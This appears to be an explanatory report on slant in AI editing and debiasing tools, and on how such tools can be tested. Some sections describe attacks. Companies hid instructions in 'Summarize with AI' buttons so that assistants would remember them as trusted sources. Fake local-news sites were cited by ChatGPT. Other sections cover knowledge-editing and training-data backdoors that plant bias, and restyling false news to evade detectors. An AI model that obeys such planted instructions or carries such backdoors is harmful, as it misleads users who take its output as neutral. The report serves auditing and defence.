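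The AI also made writers seem more alike. Writers who had seemed unsure of themselves in their own words gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. Suppose a woman who has slept in the city's shelter writes an angry, hesitant letter against closing it. After the AI edits it, readers may picture a well-off graduate with a firm opinion on housing policy. The letter still opposes the closure, but readers may no longer realize that someone who needs the shelter wrote it.

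In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues tested warnings that appeared before the writers edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One warning read, "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

The edited text also affected readers. Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. In a separate game, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI.

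Both effects were largest where the AI had distorted readers' impressions most. For the least distorted paragraphs, AI had no significant advantage in persuasion. Röttger and colleagues infer that distortion specifically drives these effects. But their measure of distortion averaged 20 qualities, including clarity and informativeness, and the AI changed weak writing the most, so readers may largely have responded to better prose. Even so, a tool that improves the prose of a slanted article could make the slant more persuasive without changing the article's position.

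### Why warnings worked in conversation but not in writing

The table compares the warnings:

| Study | Task | Content of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT | ChatGPT may be biased against your party; facts about Altman | 28% less persuasion |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Same | AI aims for balance but has limitations | No measurable effect |
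| Orchinik and Rand | Discuss politics with a chatbot | AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | 46% less persuasion |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Write an essay with slanted suggestions | The assistant is biased | No measurable effect |
| Röttger and colleagues | Edit an AI-written opinion paragraph | AI tends to change how you come across | No reliable change in editing or preference |

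People who are suspicious of an AI they are talking to can argue with it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and disputed the AI's claims more, though they weren't noticeably more dismissive. An essay writer has no one to argue with, because the AI's suggestions appear as possible next words of the writer's own argument.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, they may infer from their essay what they must believe, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. In the first two cases, a warning about the AI would do little, because the writers see the essay as their own work. The weaker effect of the list of arguments fits these two explanations. The shift among people who rejected every suggestion fits them only if the suggestions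 still influenced what those people typed. The experiments weren't designed to find out which explanation is right.

The warning's wording may matter here too, but accounts of it differ. Dolan reports that the researchers explicitly told people about the bias, while Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. If the Science News description is more accurate, the warning's failure resembles that of DiGiuseppe and Robison's general message, and the writing task may have played no part. Naaman's own description is closer to Dolan's. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes a statement in which he said that his team had told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased".

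The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Suppose each group had 270 people, the assistant moved opinions by half a point, and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point. A warning that cut the shift by 28%, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, would produce a statistically significant result only about 37% of the time. A warning that cut it by half would do so over 80% of the time. On these assumptions, the failure to find a benefit is fairly good evidence against an effect as large as Orchinik and Rand's, but not against a smaller one.

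The difference between talking and writing is probably real, since the warnings in Röttger and colleagues' study also failed, including some that named the exact distortion. But that study measured whether people edited the text, not whether their opinions changed. To settle this, a study would have to give people the same warning in both settings and measure the same opinions. Williams-Ceci also wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each slanted suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

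A journalist who works through a tool's rewrites is in much the same position as these writers. A subscriber who reads the finished article has no chatbot to contradict or essay to defend, so a publisher can't assume either that a warning will protect subscribers or that it will fail.

### From one experiment to everyday use

Experiments like these expose every participant to slanted material, but people may rarely come across it in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, when they gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. They secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of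 them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by an estimated 21 points.

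Most people saw the hidden arguments rarely or never. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to encourage one. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the arguments reached. This is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

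A debiasing tool on a news site could edit every article about the shelter without waiting for an opening, so everyone who read about the dispute there would be exposed to its slant. But changing a few words in each article may affect opinions even less than a 54-word argument. A critic therefore shouldn't multiply the effect of a survey experiment by a newspaper's circulation, and a vendor can't use the field experiment to show that its tool's slant is harmless. Both need to know how often readers see slanted edits and how much each edit changes their opinions.

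Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their trust in it was no lower.

### How small edits could add up in a network

The experiments so far measured each person separately, but people also influence one another. Someone who reads a slanted post may write a slightly different post of their own, which the tool then edits again. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop, extending a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It works as follows:

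1. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour).
2. Everyone writes a post that expresses their current opinion *x*, and the tool changes its position to *y* = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *ν*. As before, *ν* is the tool's neutral point and *m* is the weight that the original position keeps.
3. Each person reads the edited posts of the people who influence them and takes an average, giving some people more weight than others.
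4. Each person's new opinion combines their starting opinion, with weight *λ*, and the average of the posts they read, with weight 1 − *λ*.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

The weight *λ* measures how strongly people hold to their initial opinions. At 1, they would ignore everything they read, and at 0, they would give their initial opinions no weight. The tool acts like an extra acquaintance whom everybody listens to and whose opinion never changes.

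Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 on closing the shelter, and that the tool has a neutral point of 0.7 and an *m* of 0.8. The first edit moves each post to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, a shift of 0.04. If *λ* is 0.3, each reader's new opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.528. In the next round people write posts at 0.528, the tool moves them to 0.562, and opinions rise to 0.544. The table follows the same process for two levels of stubbornness:

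| Round | Opinion if *λ* = 0.3 | Opinion if *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.624 |
| Final level | 0.564 | 0.629 |

Without the tool, opinions would have stayed at 0.5. With it, they settle 0.064 higher when people give their starting view a weight of 0.3, and 0.129 higher when the weight is 0.1.

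The final shift *s* can also be calculated directly. Let *b* be the shift from one edit of the starting opinions, here 0.04. Once opinions have risen by *s*, the edited posts stand *m* · *s* + *b* above the starting level, and readers take on a share 1 − *λ* of that. Opinions stop moving when this equals the shift they already have:

*s* = (1 − *λ*) · (*m* · *s* + *b*), so *s* = (1 − *λ*) · *b* / (1 − (1 − *λ*) · *m*)

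With *λ* = 0.3, this gives 0.7 × 0.04 / 0.44 = 0.064. For this tool, the network amplifies the bias beyond the effect of one edit on a post only if *λ* is below about 0.44. With *λ* = 0.6, opinions settle only 0.024 higher, which is less than that one-off effect.

The formula also describes the average opinion in a population whose members start with different views, provided that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others in total as others have on them. The shift in the average then depends on the distance between the tool's neutral point and the population's starting average. With the other numbers unchanged, a tool with a neutral point of exactly 0.5 would lower an average of 0.7 by 0.064. If people had good reasons for leaning towards 0.7, the tool would be moving them away from a better-supported view.

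Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the simple formula with the shifts they had measured in Gemma 3 12B's edits. In one set of simulations on abortion, the tool edited every post by 60% of users and none by the rest. The final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias, and it was strongest where the starting opinions were almost evenly balanced and the AI's edits favoured the minority side. This ratio doesn't measure how far opinions moved, because even a small final shift can be many times a tiny initial one.

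Tsirtsis and colleagues used real networks and real edits but simulated the readers. They cite earlier experiments that support the original model of social influence, but nobody has tested their version on people, and they call for a large study on a real platform. The model assumes that readers take edited posts at face value and never become suspicious of the tool, although the warning experiments suggest that suspicion can make AI less persuasive. It also leaves out events and traditional news, which could easily outweigh a shift of 0.064. In the main version, a person's stubbornness and use of the tool stay fixed, though the researchers also tried a variant in which both change.

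The weights are the most doubtful numbers. With *λ* = 0.3, the posts people read determine 70% of their opinion in every round, whereas eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments barely changed opinions in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The model's rounds also have no fixed length, so it can't predict whether opinions would settle in a month or ten years.

Whether the loop exists depends on where the tool is used. On a social network that edits its users' posts, the edited posts influence what users write next, and the tool then edits those posts too. A newspaper that edits only its own articles influences its readers, but the tool doesn't edit what those readers tell each other. The amplified figures would apply to the newspaper only if its writers followed public opinion closely, so that each shift in readers' opinions appeared in the next day's articles, which the tool would then edit.

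## Testing whether slanted text can be passed off as neutral

Most of the slant measured so far in AI edits came accidentally from training or loosely worded instructions. Someone may also deliberately use a debiasing tool to make slanted or false material look neutral. The right test for this depends on which part of the tool that person controls.

| Who | What they control | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
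| A user, such as a columnist or campaigner | The text, the settings and the choice of which version to publish | Giving a false claim a calm tone |
| The operator, such as a newspaper or social network | The model, its instructions, the bias scorer and the choice of articles to edit | Moving the tool's neutral point |
| An outsider with no access to the running tool | Data the model learns from, web pages it reads, or an altered copy of the model offered for download | Planting a bias that neither the user nor the operator knows about |

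A user can get a slanted result even from a tool with no directional edit bias. Suppose a tool edits the same letter about the shelter many times, and the edits' positions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. If someone runs it ten times and publishes the version most in favour of closing the shelter, that version will, on average, be about 0.08 above the tool's typical edit. The tester should therefore report how much repeated edits vary as well as their average.

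### Calm words around a false claim

Suppose a city's debt rose by 12% under its mayor, and an opponent writes that "the mayor's reckless spree doubled the debt". A debiasing tool changes this to "the mayor's spending doubled the debt", which removes the loaded words but keeps the false claim. A reader who would have dismissed the original as a rant may assume the new version is based on the city's accounts.

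The tool worked as designed, removing loaded language and leaving the facts alone. Most of the tools described earlier don't check facts, and a bias scorer that reacts to wording would even rate the edit as an improvement.

To test whether a debiasing tool can make slanted text pass as neutral, a tester can write several claims in four versions each: true and loaded, true and calm, false and loaded, and false and calm. The tester then runs the loaded versions through the tool and counts how many false claims remain. Different readers rate the accuracy of each version, which shows whether calm wording makes the false claims more believable.

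Softer words alone may have little effect, since Feroz and Kunst found that milder synonyms did not measurably raise Republicans' trust in the headlines they tested. But they did not compare true headlines with false ones, so their results don't show how many more people would believe the claim about the debt.

### False news in a respectable style

Calm wording may also get a false story past software. Programs that classify news as real or fake learn partly from style, because false stories are often more sensational than real reporting. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested 13 of these programs on three collections of news. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false stories in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the American tabloid *National Enquirer*.

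The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for three of the detectors, before and after the rewriting. It also includes SheepDog, a detector that Wu and colleagues built to withstand this kind of rewriting. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | Political claims (PolitiFact) | Celebrity gossip (GossipCop) | Reliable news against satire, hoaxes and propaganda (LUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
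| GPT-3.5, no special training | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| Llama 2 13B, no special training | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |
| SheepDog | 88 → 81 | 76 → 74 | 93 → 86 |

Across the 13 existing detectors, the loss ranged from 2.6 to 38.3 points. In one case, RoBERTa flagged a false article claiming that cannabis oil cures cancer, but did not flag two rewritten versions that made the same claim.

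These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also overstate the effect of making false news look reputable, because half of the test made true news look disreputable. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other newspapers. On the LUN collection, rewriting false stories in the style of the *New York Times* instead of CNN changed RoBERTa's score by about 1 point. Rewriting true stories in the style of *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer* raised it by about 16 points. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from detectors rejecting true stories written in tabloid style, although the CNN and *New York Times* styles may also have been equally damaging.

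*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) supports this finding with a retest on the same data. It asked three small LLMs whether articles were real or fake. When the articles had a sensational or emotional tone, accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Neutral and objective rewrites hardly worsened the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy, and they slightly raised accuracy on celebrity gossip.

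This doesn't show that neutral rewriting is harmless, because Singh and colleagues report accuracy for true and false stories together. For example, a detector might correctly classify 70 of 100 true stories and 70 of 100 false ones. If a calm tone made every story look more credible, the detector might get 85 of the true stories right but only 55 of the false ones. Its total would still be 140, but it would mistake 15 more false stories for true ones. Testers should count the two kinds of error separately.

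Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, provide evidence that a respectable style alone can make false news harder to detect. They rewrote test articles in the style of one outlet at a time and measured how often a detector rated a random false story as more suspicious than a random true one. For an ordinary trained detector on political claims, this figure fell from 94% with the original articles to 81% with articles in the style of CNN, a larger drop than either tabloid's style caused. Detectors that learn from examples may rely on differences in style that are lost when articles are rewritten to sound like CNN, whereas the models that Singh and colleagues tested had no such training.

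Ordinary paraphrasing, with no instruction to imitate a newspaper, has smaller effects. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase true and false claims and tested 17 detectors. On claims about COVID-19, every detector did worse on the paraphrases, by about 1 to 7 points. On a collection of politicians' statements, performance improved in some cases and fell in others. Das and Dodge also found paraphrases whose emotional tone had changed even though a standard measure rated them as very similar to the originals, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that an edit has preserved a text's tone.

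### Training detectors to ignore style

During SheepDog's training, an LLM rewrites each article once in a sober tone and once in a sensational one, and the detector is penalized if its verdict changes with the style. It also learns to give reasons for rejecting a story, such as a lack of credible sources. The rewrites account for nearly all of its improvement over RoBERTa. Without them, SheepDog scored 53 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as RoBERTa, instead of 86.

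A detector trained on only a few fixed styles may still fail on a new one. Park and colleagues therefore had an LLM generate new styles throughout training. In each of ten rounds, it proposed 30 ways to rewrite the articles, and the system kept three that confused the detector, preserved the meaning and differed from one another. Some, such as a "haunting and macabre" tone, were so strange that a propagandist would be unlikely to use them.

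Across the four newspaper styles, the resulting detector ranked a false political story as more suspicious than a true one an average of 94% of the time, compared with 90% for SheepDog and 85% for the ordinary detector. It still did best when a different LLM, Google's Gemini Pro, rewrote the stories. This is a useful check because a detector might learn to recognize only one model's writing patterns.

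*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a 2026 survey, also describes training detectors on restyled misinformation so that they rely less on tone. But a detector that ignores tone still needs access to the facts. The sentence about the mayor doesn't show that the debt rose by 12%, so finding the error requires checking the accounts.

### Moving the neutral point

An operator can slant a tool without giving it any false information. The simplest way is to change its instructions, which was enough to reverse the abortion bias in the edits Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. An operator could also train the tool on edits by one side's supporters, or use a bias scorer whose neutral point is further left or right than most people would place it.

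The change can be too small to notice in any one text. For example, a tool that moves a text's position 20% of the way towards a neutral point of 0.5 shifts a letter against closing the shelter from 0.20 to 0.26 and a letter in favour from 0.80 to 0.74. If the operator raises the neutral point to 0.6, the letters end up at 0.28 and 0.76 instead. The tool still softens both, and each edited letter is only 0.02 more favourable to closure.

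A test on a handful of letters would miss this. If shifts vary from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tester needs about 200 letters, balanced between the two sides, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02. The operator could also change the instructions after the test, or use different ones for a customer it suspects of auditing.

An editor can slant a newspaper with a fair debiasing tool by running only one side's articles through it. Suppose the paper uses the tool to soften every attack on the mayor but publishes the mayor's attacks on opponents unchanged. The tool would pass every test of its edits, and the slant would show up only in a record of which articles the paper chose to edit.

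### The audit of "Explain this post"

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a real case in which an operator's instructions changed the slant of AI output. The "Explain this post" feature on the social network X uses the AI model Grok to give readers background on other people's posts. It adds context instead of editing the post, but readers may assume the context is neutral, as they may with an edited text.

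xAI, the company that develops Grok, has published the feature's instructions, so the researchers could reproduce it through the company's programming interface. They used posts about abortion from a research collection that dates from 2016. They kept only posts that were still live on X, with no more than one per account, which left 39 pro-choice posts (in favour of abortion rights) and 39 pro-life ones (against abortion).

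Grok could search X and the web, and it returned three one-sentence claims for each post. The researchers repeated this five times, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life, using examples that people had labelled.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, most supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

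To test whether the instructions caused the tilt, the researchers removed each of the feature's four guidelines in turn and ran the same posts again. Grok might have learned the tilt in training instead, or the pro-life posts could also have been easier to support with background facts.

The guideline asking for context and backstory increased the share of neutral claims, while the one asking for relevant scientific studies reduced it. A third asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Adding it to the other three guidelines increased pro-life claims and reduced both pro-choice and neutral ones. This guideline accounted for 20 points of the gap in support (11 to 28) and 5 points of the gap in opposition (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

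This is good evidence that one design choice caused most of the tilt on these posts, but it does not prove that anyone at X or xAI intended the tilt. The quoted part of the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may have wanted Grok to question conventional views on every subject. Perhaps Grok treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream one, but the audit didn't test this. A company that checks only whether its instructions sound fair could miss such an effect.

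The audit covers one topic and posts that were about ten years old. It relied on an AI judge for the labels, and a claim that supports one side may still be true and relevant. It also doesn't measure how many people read such explanations. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines a different use of Grok, in which people tag it in a public conversation. Of the 169,137 such requests collected from spring 2025, 4.4% asked Grok to explain, summarize or translate something. The replies usually reached only small audiences, but the button's reach may be very different.

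Other testers can also remove one instruction at a time if the operator publishes the instructions or gives an auditor access to them. Without the instructions, a tester may be able to measure the slant but will struggle to find its cause.

### Planting a bias in the model

Many builders start from an open model that anyone can download, alter and upload again. UnBias-Plus, for example, uses models from the Qwen3 family. An outsider could upload an altered copy with a harmless-sounding description and wait for somebody to build a tool on it.

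In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a very small alteration can do. They used knowledge editing, a family of techniques for correcting single facts in a model without retraining it, but inserted a stereotype instead, such as that the poor performer in a maths class is female. They tried three techniques: rewriting the place in the model that stores the association, briefly training one layer, and supplying the stereotype as a sentence alongside the user's question.

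They then asked questions that had no correct answer. In one, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the model must give the secretary's gender. A fair model would answer that it can't tell. The bias score is the percentage of questions on which the model picked someone anyway. The table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, after the insertion of one sentence with a gender stereotype. Each figure is an average over five such sentences, inserted one at a time:

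| Questions about | Unaltered model | Stored association rewritten | One layer trained | Sentence supplied with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.6 |

One sentence about gender therefore made the model more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation as well. But scores for disability did not rise, and supplying the sentence with the question changed little, except on sexual orientation.

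Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the alteration, so a builder who checks only that a downloaded model still works well could miss such a change. The model solved 99.6% of a set of maths problems both before and after a stored association was rewritten, and its scores for general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

The experiment used small models that are now old, and the unaltered Llama was already far from fair. Chen and colleagues measured stereotypes in answers to short questions and did not ask the altered models to rewrite anything, so it remains unknown whether a planted stereotype would change the slant of a tool's edits or how the tool treats political parties.

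They did show that false facts can also be planted in a model. After they rewrote stored associations in Llama 3 8B, it gave the planted answer to 90% of direct questions about common knowledge, such as what vaccines contain. A tool built on such a model might add the falsehood to an article while rewriting it, which is another reason to check every fact it adds.

A tester can look for this kind of damage by comparing the downloaded model with the original developer's copy on the same bias questions and editing tasks. A backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only when certain inputs appear, would be harder to find because the tester would have to try those inputs by chance. If the trigger were one politician's name, a test without that name would show nothing wrong.

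### Documented misuse in 2026

The experiments show what an attacker could do. In documented cases, people have tried to manipulate what AI systems treat as trustworthy, though none of the cases described here involved a debiasing tool.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. People who clicked saw only an offer of a summary, but the instructions were meant to make their AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft's count doesn't show how many recommendations changed, and the instructions promoted products and services, not political views. But a political group could use the same method just as well.

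Shortly before the US midterm elections, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that sites of unknown origin were promoting candidates in important House races and that ChatGPT was using these sites in its answers. Google's products did not promote the sites.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarizes a test by NPR in which ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half of the total. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Ten such sites each promoted one Democrat and belonged to a larger group of 37.

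This fully counts as laundering because material that promoted one candidate reached voters as a cited answer from an assistant that seemed impartial. The outsiders needed only websites that ChatGPT would read, not access to ChatGPT itself. A debiasing tool that searches the web for missing context could have the same weakness, so testers should check the sources of any facts it adds.

Other campaigns use AI to write the material. *Propaganda Forensics*, a study from August 2026, relies in part on leaked prompt instructions to reconstruct how one AI-driven influence campaign produced its texts. Such cases prove that people use these methods, but not that the methods work. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, though it remains unclear whether the campaigns change public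 opinion.

There is no known case of someone using a debiasing tool this way, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A false claim in calm language looks like ordinary reporting, and unless someone has kept the original, there is nothing to compare it with.

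## Testing whether an image tool can be made to choose or produce slanted pictures

A picture can slant an article without containing anything false. If a newspaper illustrates every story about a shelter with a photograph of the mayor scowling, each photograph may be genuine, relevant and correctly captioned, so a fact-checker will find nothing to correct. An image tool can add this kind of slant by choosing such a picture from an archive or by generating one. Anyone who controls the tool, its bias scorer or its training data could cause this on purpose, and a scoring error could cause it by accident.

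### How a tool finds a replacement picture

Bernard and colleagues' tool searches a large archive for the picture closest to the neutralized sentence. The result can be only as neutral as the slant scores used in the search, which rate websites rather than pictures.

A single slant score per website doesn't suit news photographs well. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* measured slant in over 60,000 pictures of 30 politicians from 20 outlets, with Reuters as the neutral baseline. Outlets differed greatly in how they showed Donald Trump and Barack Obama, but much less in how they showed the moderates Joe Manchin and Susan Collins. A website score hides this because it treats an outlet's pictures of Trump and Collins as equally slanted. The study also assumes that outlets covering the same event choose from almost the same agency photographs. If Fox News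 and CNN both published the same photograph, Bernard and colleagues' method would score it as right-leaning for Fox News and left-leaning for CNN.

Bernard and colleagues used an archive collected by Thomas and Kovashka, which covers 20 contentious issues but has no labels for neutral news sources. The tool may therefore have been trained on few examples of the neutral pictures it is supposed to find. The archive also includes more than 14,000 sets of labels from crowdworkers. Bernard and colleagues could have checked the website scores against these labels, but they don't report doing so.

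The bias scorer learns to predict a website's score from the picture alone. Bernard and colleagues planned to report its typical error, where 0.1 would be good and 0.5 poor, and its R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains. They lacked the resources to calculate either and say only that training gave "encouraging results". Even excellent figures would show only that the scorer can predict the politics of the website that published a picture.

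During training, two formulas called angular losses arrange the tool's shared space of texts and pictures. The first arranges pictures by topic:

*L* = ‖*x*ₐ − *x*ₚ‖² − 4 tan²*α* · ‖*x*ₙ − *x*꜀‖²

Here *x*ₐ is a picture, *x*ₚ is a picture from one of the 200 articles with the most similar text, *x*ₙ is a random other picture, and *x*꜀ is the midpoint between *x*ₐ and *x*ₚ. Training lowers *L* by pulling the related pictures together and pushing the random one away from their midpoint. The angle *α* sets how much weight the push gets. At 45 degrees, tan²*α* is 1, so if the related pictures are 0.4 apart and the random one is 0.1 from their midpoint, *L* is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Pushing the random picture out to 0.3 lowers *L* to 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20.

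The second formula has the same form but arranges pictures by slant. It pulls each picture towards a random one whose slant score is within 10% of its own, and away from one with a different score. Bernard and colleagues chose 10% because their own manual scores typically differed by 5% or 10%. Together, the two formulas should give each topic a left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning region.

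The two formulas can also work against each other. The second doesn't require the similarly slanted picture to be about the same topic, so training may pull a right-leaning picture about the climate towards a right-leaning one about wages. This could explain the off-topic, right-leaning pictures that the prototype returned for the two "anti-science" sentences. Bernard and colleagues also suspect such interference, though they mention the small training set and short training time too. Retraining the model without the second formula would help show whether it caused these results.

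They proposed two measures of success. If *b*(*x*) is the slant score of the original picture and *b*(*r*) that of its replacement, the measures are:

- the average of |*b*(*r*)|, which should be low because replacements should be close to neutral
- the average of |*b*(*x*)| − |*b*(*r*)|, which should be high because replacements should be closer to neutral than the originals.

They report no results for either measure, and a tool could do well on both and still be slanted. The measures don't depend on which side a picture favours, so a tool whose replacements all score -0.1 does as well as one whose replacements are split evenly between -0.1 and 0.1. They also don't account for topic, so a photograph of a fruit bowl with a score of 0 would count as a perfect replacement for any picture in the newspaper. A tester should therefore also report the average of *b*(*r*) with its sign, and ask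 people who haven't seen the scores whether each picture suits its article.

### When the scorer is wrong

Suppose the picture next to an article about the shelter has a true slant of 0.45, on the scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right), and the archive has four possible replacements. The table shows their true slant and the scores they would get from a faulty scorer that rates every picture 0.10 too far left. The last two columns show the results of a rule that allows a replacement only if its score is closer to 0 than the original's.

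| Picture | True slant | Faulty score | Allowed with true scores? | Allowed with faulty scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.35 | | |
| A | -0.30 | -0.40 | Yes | No |
| B | -0.04 | -0.14 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | No | No |

With an accurate scorer, the tool picks B, whose score is nearest to 0. The faulty scorer rates pictures too far left, so C's score of 0.02 becomes the nearest to 0. The tool picks C, and the newspaper gets a picture 0.16 further to the right than B.

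Bernard and colleagues instead expect left-leaning scores to lead to left-leaning replacements. They would be correct if the scores were too far right, which could happen if left-leaning graders saw mildly left-leaning pictures as neutral. For example, if every score were 0.20 too far right, A would score -0.10 and B 0.16, and the tool would pick A. An auditor who knows only that a scorer "leans left" can't tell which way the replacements will lean, so they have to compare the scorer's results with ratings by people from both sides.

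Comparing scores before and after an edit doesn't solve this problem. The comparison cancels out a constant error, so the tester measures the size of the change correctly. The faulty score falls by 0.33, from 0.35 to 0.02, and so does the true slant, from 0.45 to 0.12. But the tool has still picked the wrong picture, because its choice depends on where the scorer puts zero.

Someone could also change the tool's goal from finding the most neutral picture to finding the most right-leaning one. It would then pick D and make the page more slanted. The acceptance rule blocks D even with the faulty scorer, since 0.50 is further from 0 than 0.35. But the rule doesn't catch the scorer's error, because C passes easily.

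A dishonest operator could also exploit the rule. With accurate scores, it allows A, which replaces a right-leaning picture with a left-leaning one. The operator could do this to every right-leaning picture and barely change the left-leaning ones, for instance by replacing a picture at -0.45 with one at -0.44. If the originals were evenly split between 0.45 and -0.45, their average would be 0. The replacements would average -0.37, even though each one had passed. A tester should therefore check the average for the whole newspaper, using a scorer that the operator doesn't control.

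Bernard and colleagues point out that their scores reflect an American view of politics on a single left-right scale, so even a picture accurately scored near 0 may look partisan in another country.

### Planted details in generated pictures

A tool that generates pictures makes each one from a request, so there is no list of candidates to check. A request for "a senator meeting voters" doesn't specify the senator's age, clothes or expression, so the model has to choose them. An attacker who controls those choices can slant the picture while the tool still follows the request exactly.

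Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted details like these with a backdoor. They added a small number of doctored examples to the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Afterwards, two ordinary words in the same prompt were enough to bring out the planted detail. If the user asked for a president who was writing, for example, the model usually drew a bald man in a red tie. The table shows how often each detail appeared when the prompts varied but always contained both words:

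| Planted detail | Ordinary model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| President in front of a yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Old Chinese person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

Naseh and colleagues summarize this as 4 to 8 times more bias. That fits most of the rows, but the share of old Chinese people rose only about 1.6 times. They put the cost of an attack at $12 to $18, and at $10 to $15 in the published version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025). The image generators they attacked are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

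Users are unlikely to notice such a backdoor because the pictures match their prompts as well as before. A single picture of a bald president doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since some presidents are bald. A tester would need to generate many pictures with the right pair of words. Even 100 nouns and 100 verbs make 10,000 pairs, which would take 200,000 pictures to test at 20 per pair. Attackers can also avoid attention by making the detail appear only some of the time.

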